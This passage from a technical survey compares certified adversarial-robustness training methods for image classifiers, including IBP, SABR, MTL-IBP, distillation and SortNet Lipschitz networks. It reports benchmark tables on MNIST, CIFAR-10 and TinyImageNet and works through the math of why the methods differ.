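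Mao and colleagues compared certified accuracy with the tightness of the IBP boxes, where 1 means that IBP is exact. At the smaller radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10, methods with lower tightness always had higher certified accuracy. The best networks had a tightness close to zero, which makes IBP nearly useless for verifying them. At the larger radii, the relationship was much less clear.

Another suspected cause of IBP's lower accuracy was its tendency to switch neurons off, since a neuron that stays off adds no error to the bounds but also contributes nothing to the prediction. The evidence for this is weaker. On MNIST at radius 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP left fewer neurons active than IBP did but still had better clean and certified accuracy.

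### CROWN-IBP and the paradox of tighter bounds

An obvious remedy is to train on a tighter bound, as CROWN-IBP does with its linear relaxation of the final margin. If the input z to a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

c·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l),

for any slope c from 0 to 1. For an interval from −1 to 2, the upper line is (2/3)·(z + 1). IBP would keep only the interval from 0 to 2. The two lines also preserve the output's dependence on z, so a backward pass from the logits to the pixels can cancel positive and negative contributions before it takes the worst case. A ReLU that stays on or off needs no relaxation. In the five-pair network, where all of them stay on, the backward pass gives the exact gap of 0.5.

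The original CROWN-IBP starts training with these linear bounds and can then shift gradually to plain IBP bounds. It could not scale to TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. A later version bounds the loss directly instead of each logit difference, which divides the asymptotic computation time by the number of classes.

However, training with linear relaxations throughout often gives worse networks than training with IBP, although the same relaxations work better for verification. The rougher loss surface mentioned earlier is one explanation. Mao and colleagues also cite research that attributes the worse results to jumps in the loss and its excessive sensitivity to the weights. Jumps can come from the lower line, where a common rule sets c to 1 if u is larger than −l and to 0 otherwise. Unlike IBP's bounds, which have no such switch, the resulting bound can change abruptly when a tiny change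 in the weights moves an interval across this threshold.

Tuned CROWN-IBP certified 1.1 points more than IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 2.3 points more on TinyImageNet, but 2.7 points less on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. These results do not fully support *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), which describes the disadvantage of tighter relaxations as consistent. A partly tighter bound can help at small radii, but much less than the mixed losses do.

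### Mixing an attack with IBP

The newer, more successful remedies keep IBP but reduce its influence by training on a loss between the IBP loss and the loss from an adversarial attack. The IBP loss is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, and the attack loss is a lower bound because the attack may not find the worst perturbation.

#### SABR

SABR applies IBP to a small part of the perturbation box:

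1. Run an attack to find a perturbed image with a high loss.
2. Choose a fraction λ between 0 and 1. Move the attacked image back toward the original just far enough that a box of half-width λε around it fits inside the full box.
3. Apply IBP to this small box and compute the loss from the resulting worst-case logits.

SABR is ordinary IBP training when λ = 1 and adversarial training when λ = 0. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it also multiplies the bounds by 0.8 before each ReLU, which further weakens IBP's influence.

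The best λ can be very small. The original SABR experiments on TinyImageNet used λ = 0.4 and reached 28.85% clean and 20.46% certified accuracy. De Palma and colleagues lowered λ to 0.01, increased the penalty on weight size, and reached 38.68% and 25.85%.

#### TAPS and STAPS

TAPS divides the network instead of the input box. It applies IBP to the first layers to get a box of possible hidden values, then uses an attack to search this box for the values that produce the worst output from the remaining layers. The box is too large, but the attack may miss the worst point inside it, so the two errors partly cancel. TAPS runs a separate attack for each incorrect class. STAPS combines TAPS with SABR by starting from SABR's small input box.

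In the five-pair network, suppose IBP covers the first three pairs and an attack covers the last two. The hidden box has half-widths of 8ε, and the smallest gap inside it is 0.6 − 16ε. At ε = 0.05, this gap is −0.2, compared with −1.0 for IBP alone.

#### MTL-IBP, CC-IBP and Exp-IBP

De Palma and colleagues asked whether such elaborate constructions were necessary. They proposed that the important property is a single setting α that moves the loss continuously from the attack loss at α = 0 to the IBP loss at α = 1, never decreasing on the way. They call such losses expressive, prove that SABR's loss is one of them, and introduce three simpler examples:

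- **MTL-IBP** averages the two losses: (1 − α)·L_attack + α·L_IBP.
- **CC-IBP** averages the logit gaps before computing the loss: cross-entropy of (1 − α)·(gaps under attack) + α·(gaps guaranteed by IBP).
- **Exp-IBP** averages the logarithms of the losses, which gives L_attack^(1−α) · L_IBP^α.

The next table gives the values for the five-pair network at ε = 0.05, with α and SABR's λ both set to 0.5.

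| Training loss | Logit gap used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Exp-IBP | none | 0.79 |
| TAPS (three pairs by IBP) | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| CC-IBP | −0.25 | 0.83 |
| SABR | −0.25 | 0.83 |
| MTL-IBP | none | 0.89 |
| IBP only | −1.00 | 1.31 |

SABR and CC-IBP agree here because the network is linear as long as its ReLUs stay on, but in general they differ. The MTL-IBP loss is never below the CC-IBP or Exp-IBP loss at the same α, so MTL-IBP needs a smaller α for a similar effect. If the attack leaves a wide gap between the true class and a rival class, a loose IBP bound for that rival adds little to the CC-IBP loss but still raises the MTL-IBP loss.

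In practice, the weights are far below 0.5. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma and colleagues set α to 0.01 for CC-IBP, 0.004 for MTL-IBP and 0.095 for Exp-IBP. Even this small IBP term is enough to let verifiers handle a network that they otherwise could not.

With comparable tuning, SABR, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP reach similar results, which supports the view that the exact recipe is secondary. Exp-IBP's lead on ImageNet64 is less informative because De Palma and colleagues tried only α values of at least 0.05 there, to keep verification tractable, and at equal α Exp-IBP gives the IBP term less influence than MTL-IBP does. In CTBENCH, STAPS and MTL-IBP are only 0.2 points apart on CIFAR-10, so their order could easily depend on tuning, which Kaulen and colleagues re-examined in 2026.

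### The training loss is no longer a bound

The IBP loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low enough value proves that the image is robust. None of the mixed losses has this property. In the five-pair network, suppose a weak attack finds a gap of 0.58 when the true minimum is 0.5. CC-IBP with α = 0.01 then uses a gap of 0.99 · 0.58 − 0.01 · 1.0 ≈ 0.56, which is above the true minimum, so its loss is below the true worst-case loss. SABR has the same problem because its small box may not contain the worst perturbation.

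A separate verifier therefore has to produce the certificate after training. De Palma and colleagues first try IBP and CROWN, which uses a linear relaxation throughout the network. If neither certifies an image, they run branch and bound for up to 30 minutes. An image left undecided counts as uncertified, so the unsound training loss can reduce the number of certificates but cannot make any of them false.

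Branch and bound works best when few ReLUs can switch within the perturbation box. A small radius and certified training both help keep that number low. On MNIST at radius 0.1, Mao and colleagues found that the share of ReLUs that switched was about a third as large with IBP training as with a strong form of adversarial training.

#### A closer estimate is not always better

SABR and TAPS were designed to estimate the worst-case loss accurately. De Palma and colleagues tested whether accuracy was the right target. They trained networks on 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images with several values of α, then estimated the worst-case loss on 100 held-out images by running branch and bound for 15 seconds on each logit difference. For each method, they compared the α whose training loss was closest to this estimate with the α that gave the lowest sum of clean loss and branch-and-bound loss.

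These are the test results at 2/255 after retraining on all the training images:

| Method | Closest estimate, clean / certified | Lowest summed loss, clean / certified |
|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | 81.93 / 61.12 | 79.95 / 63.70 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.86 / 62.43 | 79.26 / 63.33 |
| SABR | 81.48 / 60.01 | 79.69 / 63.33 |

The closest estimate gave lower certified accuracy every time, but higher clean accuracy. The experiment shows that an accurate estimate is not the best target, although using one made little difference overall, since the sum of the two accuracies differed by only 0.3 to 1.5 points.

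The better settings at 2/255 also overestimated the worst-case loss on average, though they are not guaranteed to do so for a particular image. One likely reason is that the attack in this setting can change pixels by up to 4.2/255, more than twice the certified radius.

### What the losses gain and what the verifier gains

SortNet's certificates do not depend on branch and bound, so part of the IBP family's lead might come from the verifier rather than from training. One can separate the two effects by verifying the mixed-loss networks with methods that need less computation, as De Palma and colleagues did in an appendix. All figures here are certified accuracies in percent, and the MTL-IBP networks are from De Palma and colleagues, not from CTBENCH.

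| Dataset | Training | IBP | Better of CROWN and IBP | Branch and bound | SortNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CC-IBP | 0.00 | 52.37 | 63.78 | 56.94 |
| | MTL-IBP | 0.00 | 51.35 | 63.24 | 56.94 |
| | Exp-IBP | 0.00 | 47.87 | 61.65 | 56.94 |
| TinyImageNet | CC-IBP | 0.05 | 23.58 | 26.39 | 18.18 |
| | MTL-IBP | 0.11 | 23.65 | 26.09 | 18.18 |
| | Exp-IBP | 0.01 | 22.96 | 26.18 | 18.18 |
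| ImageNet64 | CC-IBP | 0.92 | 10.64 | 11.87 | 9.54 |
| | MTL-IBP | 1.41 | 10.87 | 12.13 | 9.54 |
| | Exp-IBP | 0.19 | 11.42 | 13.30 | 9.54 |

On CIFAR-10, CC-IBP's lead over SortNet in certified accuracy depends entirely on branch and bound. Without it, CC-IBP is 4.6 points behind. Branch and bound adds 11.4 points, which puts CC-IBP 6.8 points ahead.

On the larger datasets, by contrast, the IBP-based methods lead even before branch and bound is used. On TinyImageNet, CC-IBP is 5.4 points ahead of SortNet with the verifiers that need less compute, and branch and bound adds another 2.8. On ImageNet64, half of Exp-IBP's 3.8-point lead comes from those verifiers and half from branch and bound. The verifier does not directly affect the lead in clean accuracy, which is between 5 and 13 points on all three datasets.

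This comparison is somewhat unfair to the faster verifiers, IBP and CROWN, because De Palma and colleagues chose α with branch and bound in mind. A larger α would make the networks easier to certify with IBP or CROWN but would reduce clean accuracy.

Branch and bound could have raised the certified accuracy of plain IBP's CIFAR-10 network by at most 0.11 points. Reducing the weight of the IBP loss and adding an ordinary clean loss is not enough either. When De Palma and colleagues replaced the attacked images in CC-IBP with the original ones, and raised α to make the network easier to verify, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 80.09% to 82.12% but certified accuracy fell from 63.78% to 38.80%. In CC-IBP, training on attacked images makes the network robust, the small IBP term keeps it verifiable, and branch and bound proves robustness where IBP can't.

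Using an attack at all matters much more than how strong it is. A single-step attack gave 62.94% certified accuracy, less than a point below the eight-step attack.

### Linearity grafting

Another way to make an adversarially trained network verifiable is linearity grafting, which replaces selected ReLUs with linear functions whose slopes and offsets are learned. These functions need no relaxation, so they add no error to a linear bound, and branch and bound doesn't have to split them.

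Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, choose which ReLUs to replace by their influence on the network's local Lipschitz constant in the ℓ∞ norm. They score each neuron by multiplying the width of its interval by the largest absolute weight connecting it to a selected neuron in the next layer. Working backward from the last layer, they replace high-scoring ReLUs that are often unstable, meaning they can switch within the radius. They then continue adversarial training, optionally with an extra loss meant to push the remaining unstable ReLUs toward being always on or always off.

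They claim that replacing unstable ReLUs with lines of slope at most 1 can't increase the local Lipschitz constant. As stated, this is false for the exact constant. ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, which has slope 1, but replacing both ReLUs with lines of slope 1 gives x − (−x) = 2x. In their experiments, the constant fell from 65.95 after adversarial training to 16.63 with grafting and the extra loss, compared with 20.82 for an IBP-trained network.

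Han and Kim compared the method with certified training on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, using a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. They measured certified accuracy on the first 1,000 test images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 80.13% | 36.70% |
| IBP | 61.47% | 49.50% |
| Grafting | 73.16% | 51.60% |
| Grafting with extra loss | 71.09% | 52.00% |
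| MTL-IBP | 71.52% | 57.00% |
| MTL-IBP, CTBENCH version | 70.99% | 58.30% |

Grafting beats plain IBP on both measures without an IBP term in the loss. But MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is at least five points higher at a similar clean accuracy. Which ReLUs are grafted also seems to matter less than the theory implies. When Han and Kim grafted the lowest-scoring neurons instead of the highest-scoring ones, certified accuracy fell from 52.0% to 51.7%, a difference of three images.

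The gain over adversarial training was larger on a network with 17 million parameters, where certified accuracy rose from 0.2% to 32.3%. Combining the extra loss with a penalty on large weights and the removal of small ones brought certified accuracy to 51.4%, but clean accuracy fell from 89.56% to 68.86%.

### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

The best results of 2026 come from distillation, which trains one network (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). Adversarially trained networks are well suited as teachers because they have higher clean accuracy and resistance to attacks.

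*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) adds a distillation term to CC-IBP to get CC-Dist. The student is trained to match the features (the values that enter the last layer) of a teacher with the same architecture. CC-Dist mixes the student's features under attack with IBP bounds on those features, just as CC-IBP mixes logit gaps, then penalises the largest squared distance from the teacher's features on the unperturbed image.

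AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, is simpler. It keeps MTL-IBP's weighted sum but replaces the attack loss:

loss = (1 − α) · KL(teacher on the clean image ‖ student on the attacked image) + α · L_IBP.

So the student learns to give, even under attack, the answer the teacher gives on the clean input. Melis and colleagues suggest that this works because the teacher sets a finite target. If the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 to two classes, the ideal logit gap between them is ln 8 ≈ 2.1. Ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as the gap widens, and wide gaps tend to require steeper functions.

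| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | ImageNet64, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP, De Palma's 2026 run | 79.51 / 63.50 | 41.28 / 26.53 | 25.94 / 13.69 |
| CC-Dist | 81.55 / 64.60 | 43.78 / 27.88 | 28.17 / 13.96 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 40.06 / 28.19 | none |

The improvement from CC-IBP to CC-Dist is small but reliable. Over six runs, De Palma found average gains of 0.6 to 1.2 points in certified accuracy and 1.8 to 2.6 points in clean accuracy, and the confidence intervals did not overlap on any of the three datasets. The student's verifiability does not come from the teacher, since branch and bound certified 64.4% of the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images for the student but only 1.2% for the teacher.

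AD-CERT's advantage over CC-Dist is less clear. Its certified accuracy is 0.5 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 higher on TinyImageNet, but its clean accuracy is 2.3 and 3.7 points lower. When Melis and colleagues trained both methods with the same teacher and code, AD-CERT's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 5.4 points higher (65.20% against 59.80%). But that CC-Dist result is 4.8 points below De Palma's published result. Melis and colleagues used the same IBP weight and penalty on large weights as De Palma, and they name the teacher as the main remaining difference. The larger gap may therefore reflect a teacher that suits AD-CERT better.

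The two papers also report different results on whether a student should match its teacher's features or logits. When De Palma matched logits instead of features, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 64.60% to 63.65%. Melis and colleagues found logits better, but the two methods differ. De Palma's version compares the teacher with a mixture that includes IBP bounds, while AD-CERT keeps those bounds out of the distillation term.

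## Large ℓ∞ radii: where Lipschitz networks lead

On CIFAR-10, IBP-based training leads at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, but Lipschitz networks lead at 8/255. MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is 7.5 points above SortNet's at the smaller radius and 5.0 points below it at the larger one.

*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced SortNet, which generalises an earlier 1-Lipschitz network, the ℓ∞-distance net. The ℓ∞-distance net appears in the next table with its best published training. The other rows are ReLU networks from the IBP family. AD-CERT's figures come from Melis and colleagues, and the rest come from CTBENCH.

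| Method | Clean accuracy | Correct under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SortNet | 54.84% | 41.50% | 40.39% |
| ℓ∞-distance net | 54.30% | 41.84% | 40.06% |
| AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |
| SABR | 52.71% | 36.11% | 35.34% |
| IBP | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |
| TAPS | 49.96% | 35.69% | 35.25% |
| STAPS | 51.49% | 35.54% | 35.11% |
| CROWN-IBP | 48.25% | 32.77% | 32.59% |

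The attacks differ between papers, so small differences in the middle column mean little. The large difference does matter, because SortNet is certified on more images than any ReLU network in the table classifies correctly under attack. Even a perfect verifier could not raise those networks' certified accuracy to SortNet's.

SortNet's certified accuracy also compares well with the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack. In CTBENCH, a network trained with PGD classified 35.93% of images correctly under attack at this radius. One trained with a stronger method, EDAC, classified 42.48% correctly, which is 2.1 points above SortNet's certified accuracy. But EDAC's clean accuracy is 78.95%, 24 points above SortNet's.

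The 40.39% is the best of eight training runs. The median was 40.08%, and the worst run, at 39.29%, was still more than three points above AD-CERT.

No method published since 2022 appears to have beaten SortNet's certified accuracy here without extra training data. Melis and colleagues still list it first in their June 2026 comparison, which leaves out networks trained on generated images. Those networks can score higher. CC-Dist, the other distillation method, has slightly higher clean accuracy (55.13%) but a certified accuracy of only 35.52%.

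However, the evidence for this lead comes from a single dataset. De Palma and colleagues compared their losses with earlier work on CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and ImageNet64, and another method had a better trade-off only on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

### The near tie on MNIST

MNIST has a large-radius test too, at 0.3, but SortNet does not lead there. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent.

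| Method | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| SortNet | 99.01 / 98.14 | 98.46 / 93.40 |
| IBP | 98.87 / 98.26 | 98.54 / 93.80 |
| SABR | 99.08 / 98.40 | 98.66 / 93.68 |
| MTL-IBP | 99.18 / 98.37 | 98.74 / 93.90 |
| TAPS | 99.16 / 98.52 | 98.56 / 93.95 |
| AD-CERT | 99.25 / 98.53 | 98.85 / 93.98 |

SortNet trails TAPS, the best CTBENCH network, by 38 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.1 and by 55 at radius 0.3. Plain IBP is also slightly ahead of SortNet. In 2022 SortNet was ahead, because the best IBP results were then 97.95% at radius 0.1 and 93.10% at radius 0.3. CTBENCH's retuning has since raised IBP by 0.7 points at radius 0.3. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the same retuning added only 0.3 points, so SortNet still leads.

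The methods nearly tie partly because their remaining errors are mostly on the same images. Mao and colleagues counted how many of six differently trained networks had a certificate for each MNIST image. At radius 0.1, 93 images had no certificate from any of the six networks, and at radius 0.3, 452 had none. If the networks failed independently, there would be practically no such images.

A radius of 0.3 is also less demanding than it sounds. Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, and a change of 0.3 cannot move them to the middle of the range. Neighbouring objects in a colour photograph often differ by much less than black and white do, and changing every colour value by 8/255 can remove much of that difference.

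### Why bounded weights fail in the ℓ∞ norm

SortNet's design is unusual because the ℓ∞ version of the standard ℓ2 design does not work. In ℓ2, researchers build a 1-Lipschitz network by keeping every layer's spectral norm at 1 or below. The ℓ∞ version keeps the sum of the absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights at 1 or below. Such a neuron can average its inputs, but it can give one input a large weight only if the others have weights near zero.

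Logical OR shows the cost. Suppose an input consists of d values, each 0 or 1, and belongs to class 1 if at least one of them is 1. Any two different inputs are an ℓ∞ distance of 1 apart, so a classifier that picks the class of the nearest known input is robust up to a radius of 1/2. Zhang and colleagues prove that a network with bounded weights cannot come close to this when d is large. If its activations are 1-Lipschitz and act on each neuron separately, the margin certificate is at most

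1/(2d)

for at least one of the inputs. The same limit applies to AND, to majority votes, to parity, and to every other non-constant rule that depends only on how many of the values are 1.

#### The case of two inputs

With d = 2, three data points are enough for the proof: (0, 0) in class 0, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) in class 1. We compare the network's values at (0, 0) with those at each of the other two points.

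1. A first-layer neuron with weights w₁ and w₂ changes by at most |w₁| in one comparison and at most |w₂| in the other. The two changes add up to at most |w₁| + |w₂|, which is at most 1.
2. A neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of these changes, and its weights again have absolute values totalling at most 1. Its own two changes therefore also add up to at most 1. This repeats at every depth.
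3. Both logits obey the same limit, so their changes over the two comparisons total at most 2. In at least one comparison, they total at most 1.
4. The gap between the logits then changes by at most 1 in that comparison. Since the two points have different labels, the gap must change sign, so the margins at the two points add up to at most 1. One of them is at most 1/2.
5. The ℓ∞ certificate of a 1-Lipschitz network is half the margin, so it is at most 1/4 at that point.

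A plain average reaches this limit. With f₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1/4 and f₀ = −f₁, the margin is 1/2 at all three points.

With d inputs, there are d comparisons, but each neuron's changes still total at most 1. A logit can therefore move by only 1/d in a typical comparison, which gives the general bound. For an OR over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the certificate would be at most 1/1568, or about 0.0006.

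#### A limit on the certificate

The theorem restricts the margin certificate, and the true robustness of the same network can be much better. Take

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 1), h₂ = ReLU((x₂ − x₁)/2), f₁ = h₁/3 + 2h₂/3 − 1/2, f₀ = −f₁.

All the weights obey the constraint. Near the data points, f₁ = max(x₁, x₂)/3 − 1/6, so the network predicts class 1 exactly when the larger input exceeds 1/2. No perturbation smaller than 1/2 can change its prediction at any of the three points. But the bound on the weights forces the network to scale the maximum down to a third, so its margins are only 1/3 and the certificate is only 1/6.

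No network of this type can compute a full-size maximum. Zhang and colleagues show that, with inputs between 0 and 1, its error is at least 1/2 − 1/(2d) on some input. Always outputting 1/2 gives an error of at most 1/2, so for large d the network is hardly better than a constant.

#### Why MaxMin is not enough

In ℓ2, MaxMin and the absolute value are equivalent up to a rotation. That rotation has a norm of √2 in ℓ∞, so the two activations are not equivalent there. The 1/(2d) limit applies to the absolute value, which acts on single neurons, but not to MaxMin, because MaxMin compares neurons with each other.

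But MaxMin compares only two values at a time, so it needs many layers to compute a maximum. Finding the largest of d values by pairwise comparison takes about log₂ d rounds, as in a knockout tournament. A MaxMin network with M layers has an error of at least 1/2 − 2^(M−2)/d when approximating the maximum, which is 0.495 for four layers and 784 pixels.

Arbitrary Boolean rules require even more depth. On inputs of 0 and 1, a MaxMin network can do no more than a circuit of NOT gates and two-input AND and OR gates. Such a circuit with M layers and one output has fewer than 2^(M+1) gates. Zhang and colleagues cite a classic result, which they trace to Shannon, that most Boolean functions of d variables need on the order of 2^d/d gates. M must therefore grow in proportion to d.

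MaxMin networks for ℓ∞ had no more than four layers because deeper ones were hard to train. On MNIST, the MaxMin network in Zhang and colleagues' comparison has 97.0% clean accuracy, but its certified accuracy is 79.0% at radius 0.1 and only 2.0% at radius 0.3.

### The ℓ∞-distance neuron

An ℓ∞-distance neuron has no weighted sum at all. It stores a vector w and a bias b, and computes

y = ‖x − w‖∞ + b,

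the largest difference between an input and the matching entry of w, plus the bias. If every input moves by at most ε, every one of those differences moves by at most ε, and so does the largest. The neuron is therefore 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm whatever its parameters are. A layer of such neurons is too, and so is any stack of these layers. Training can change w and b freely, with no constraint to enforce.

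The neuron can also compute a maximum. If every entry of w is −c and the bias is −c, then

y = max |xᵢ + c| − c = max xᵢ,

as long as c is large enough to make every xᵢ + c positive. For the inputs 0.3 and 0.9 and c = 2, the differences are 2.3 and 2.9, and the output is 2.9 − 2 = 0.9.

Two layers of these neurons solve the OR problem with the largest possible certified radius. The first computes m, the maximum of the inputs. The second computes f₁ = |m + 2| − 2, which equals m, and f₀ = |m − 2| − 1, which equals 1 − m near the data. The margin is 1 at every data point, so the certified radius is 1/2 for any number of inputs.

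Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that a two-layer ℓ∞-distance net can represent every Boolean function. It can also compute the k-th largest input for any k, over any bounded range of inputs. The theorem doesn't guarantee a network of practical size, because their construction writes the Boolean function as an OR of ANDs, and parity of d values requires a separate AND for each of the 2^(d−1) inputs with an odd number of ones.

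Training is the harder part. Only the input with the largest difference affects the neuron's output, so only that input receives a gradient. The remedy is to start with a smoother function, the ℓp norm

(Σ |xᵢ − wᵢ|^p)^(1/p),

in which every input has some influence, and to increase p during training. This norm approaches the ℓ∞ norm as p grows. For SortNet, which borrows the technique, p rises from 8 to 1,000 and is infinite in the last few epochs. The final network is therefore an exact ℓ∞ network.

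Results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 show how much training matters. The first ℓ∞-distance net, from 2021, reached 33.30% certified accuracy, less than a well-trained IBP network. A better training strategy, published the next year, raised this to 40.06%. Both nets used the same kind of neuron, so the neuron's ability to represent Boolean functions cannot explain the difference.

### From the maximum to SortNet

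A distance neuron uses only the largest value and discards the rest. SortNet sorts all of them and takes a weighted sum:

y = w₁·v₍₁₎ + w₂·v₍₂₎ + … + w_d·v₍d₎, where v = |x + b|.

Here v₍ₖ₎ is the k-th largest entry of v, and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1. If every entry of v moves by at most ε, the k-th largest also moves by at most ε, so the neuron is 1-Lipschitz. Setting w₁ to 1 and the other weights to 0 recovers the distance neuron. Each neuron has its own bias vector b, so the same inputs can be ranked differently in different neurons.

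#### Geometric weights and random masks

Sorting thousands of values for every neuron would take too long. Zhang and colleagues avoid it by fixing the weights as

wₖ = (1 − ρ)·ρ^(k−1),

with ρ between 0 and 1. For ρ = 0.3, the weights are 0.7, 0.21, 0.063 and so on. During training, the program drops each input at random with probability ρ and takes the maximum of the ones that remain. The k-th largest value is the result only if it survives and all the k − 1 larger ones are dropped, which has a probability of exactly (1 − ρ)·ρ^(k−1). On average, then, the random maximum equals the weighted sum.

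For the values 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 with ρ = 0.3, the masked maximum is 0.9 with probability 0.7, 0.5 with probability 0.21, 0.2 with probability 0.063, and 0 when the mask removes all three. Its average is about 0.748, the same as the weighted sum. The absolute value in v matters because the estimate is correct only for nonnegative values.

In each training step, the masked network is an ordinary ℓ∞-distance net with some neurons missing. This resembles dropout and may reduce overfitting in the same way.

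The certificate involves no randomness because, after training, the network computes the weighted sum directly, using only the ten largest values. Leaving out the others changes a neuron's output by at most ρ¹⁰ times the largest value, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶ times that value when ρ = 0.3. The shortened sum is still 1-Lipschitz, since removing weights cannot raise their total, so the certificate is valid for the network that runs after training.

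#### What training aims for

The loss is the sum of a cross-entropy term and a hinge term. Cross-entropy pushes the network toward correct predictions, and its weight shrinks to a hundredth of its initial value during training. The hinge term applies only to images that the network already classifies correctly, and it vanishes once the margin reaches a threshold θ. For the CIFAR-10 test at radius 8/255, θ is 48/255. The certified radius is half the margin, so the hinge term encourages a radius up to three times the one tested. For the test at 2/255, θ is 16/255, which corresponds to four times the tested radius.

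The CIFAR-10 network has six fully connected layers, the first five with 5,120 neurons each. It has no convolutions, so its architecture does not encode which pixels are neighbours. Zhang and colleagues suggest convolutional versions for future work.

#### How much sorting adds

The evidence on SortNet's advantage over the distance net is mixed. Under the same training recipe, raising ρ from 0 to about 0.3 often increased certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than five points. But the best distance net was trained with a different recipe, and SortNet beats it by only 0.33 points at 8/255. When Zhang and colleagues cut SortNet's training time below the distance net's, its certified accuracy at that radius was 39.81%, slightly lower than the distance net's. At 2/255, SortNet with shortened training still reached 56.05%, compared with 54.12% for the distance net.

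Most of Lipschitz networks' lead over IBP-based training at 8/255 comes from the distance neuron and its training method. Sorting contributes more at the smaller radius, where Lipschitz networks trail IBP-based training.

### SortNet+MLP: a Lipschitz body with an IBP head

SortNet also has a composite version that uses both kinds of certificate in one network. The body has five SortNet layers that turn the image into a vector of features. The head is an ordinary multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer of 512 neurons and no limit on its weights.

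Since the body is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, a perturbation of size ε changes each feature by at most ε. The features therefore lie in a box of half-width ε around their unperturbed values, which IBP can take as input. IBP then propagates this box through the two layers of the head and certifies the image if the true class's logit is guaranteed to remain the largest. IBP's error grows with depth, so it grows little over two layers.

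The loss is similar to SortNet's, with IBP's guaranteed margin in the hinge term. As in ordinary IBP training, the training radius increases gradually, here to 1.1 times the test radius.

| CIFAR-10 radius | SortNet, clean / certified | SortNet+MLP, clean / certified |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 65.96 / 56.67 | 67.72 / 56.94 |
| 8/255 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 54.13 / 39.99 |

The head helps slightly at the small radius and hurts slightly at the large one, though the differences in certified accuracy are within the spread of the eight runs. For TinyImageNet and ImageNet64, Zhang and colleagues used only the composite network. The best "Lipschitz" results at small radii, including 56.94% for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, therefore rely on IBP to a small extent.

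### Why IBP-based training stalls near 35%

At 8/255, IBP with improved initialisation reached a certified accuracy of 34.97% in 2021, and the best ReLU network, trained with AD-CERT, reached 35.84% in 2026. At 2/255, the gap between the two methods is 12 points, with 52.85% for IBP and 65.08% for AD-CERT. The mixed losses improved clean accuracy at 8/255 from 48.5% for IBP to about 54% but left certified accuracy almost unchanged.

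#### Growing boxes

The error of an IBP bound grows with the radius. In the five-pair network from the worked example, the true gap between the logits is at least 0.6 − 2ε, while IBP with a merged last layer guarantees only 0.6 − 32ε. At ε = 2/255, IBP guarantees a gap of 0.35, which proves robustness. At ε = 8/255, its bound is −0.40, so it can't prove robustness, even though the true gap is still at least 0.54, down slightly from at least 0.58 at the smaller radius.

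In ordinary networks the growth can be even faster. A ReLU that stays off for every small perturbation adds no width to the box, but a larger box can push the ReLU's upper bound above zero, and the ReLU then widens the box at every later layer. Branch and bound also has more cases to split as a result.

In a layer of distance neurons, by contrast, each output changes by at most the largest change in any input, so a box never gets wider from one layer to the next, at any depth or radius. An ordinary linear layer has this property only if its weights obey the ℓ∞ constraint, and then it can no longer compute a maximum.

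#### Regularization that training cannot give up

At 2/255, the mixed losses work by making the IBP term very small. Mao, Müller and colleagues show why this fails at 8/255. The next table gives their results for four certified training methods on the same four-layer CIFAR-10 network. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers. COLT uses attacks but no IBP bounds, and IBP-R uses IBP only as a weak penalty. A tightness of 1 again means IBP is exact.

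| Training | Tightness, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Tightness, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLT | 0.009 | 60.7% | 0.057 | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 62.0% | 0.124 | 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 57.7% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 51.3% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

The two methods with the loosest boxes have the highest certified accuracy at the small radius and the lowest at the large radius. SABR's reliance on IBP is adjustable, and at 8/255 its boxes end up almost as tight as IBP's, with almost the same certified accuracy.

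MTL-IBP's settings changed in the same way. De Palma and colleagues found the best trade-off at 8/255 with an IBP weight α of around 0.5, over a hundred times the 0.004 they used at 2/255. With so much IBP in the loss, the network has most of the drawbacks of plain IBP training.

Distillation does not remove this loss of clean accuracy. AD-CERT's student has 9.5 points less clean accuracy than its adversarially trained teacher at 2/255, and 19.9 points less at 8/255 (53.69% compared with 73.55%). Larger networks do not help much either. When Mao, Müller and colleagues doubled the width of the usual seven-layer network, certified accuracy at 8/255 fell from 34.17% to 33.98% with IBP and rose from 34.12% to 34.95% with SABR.

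#### Little left for the verifier

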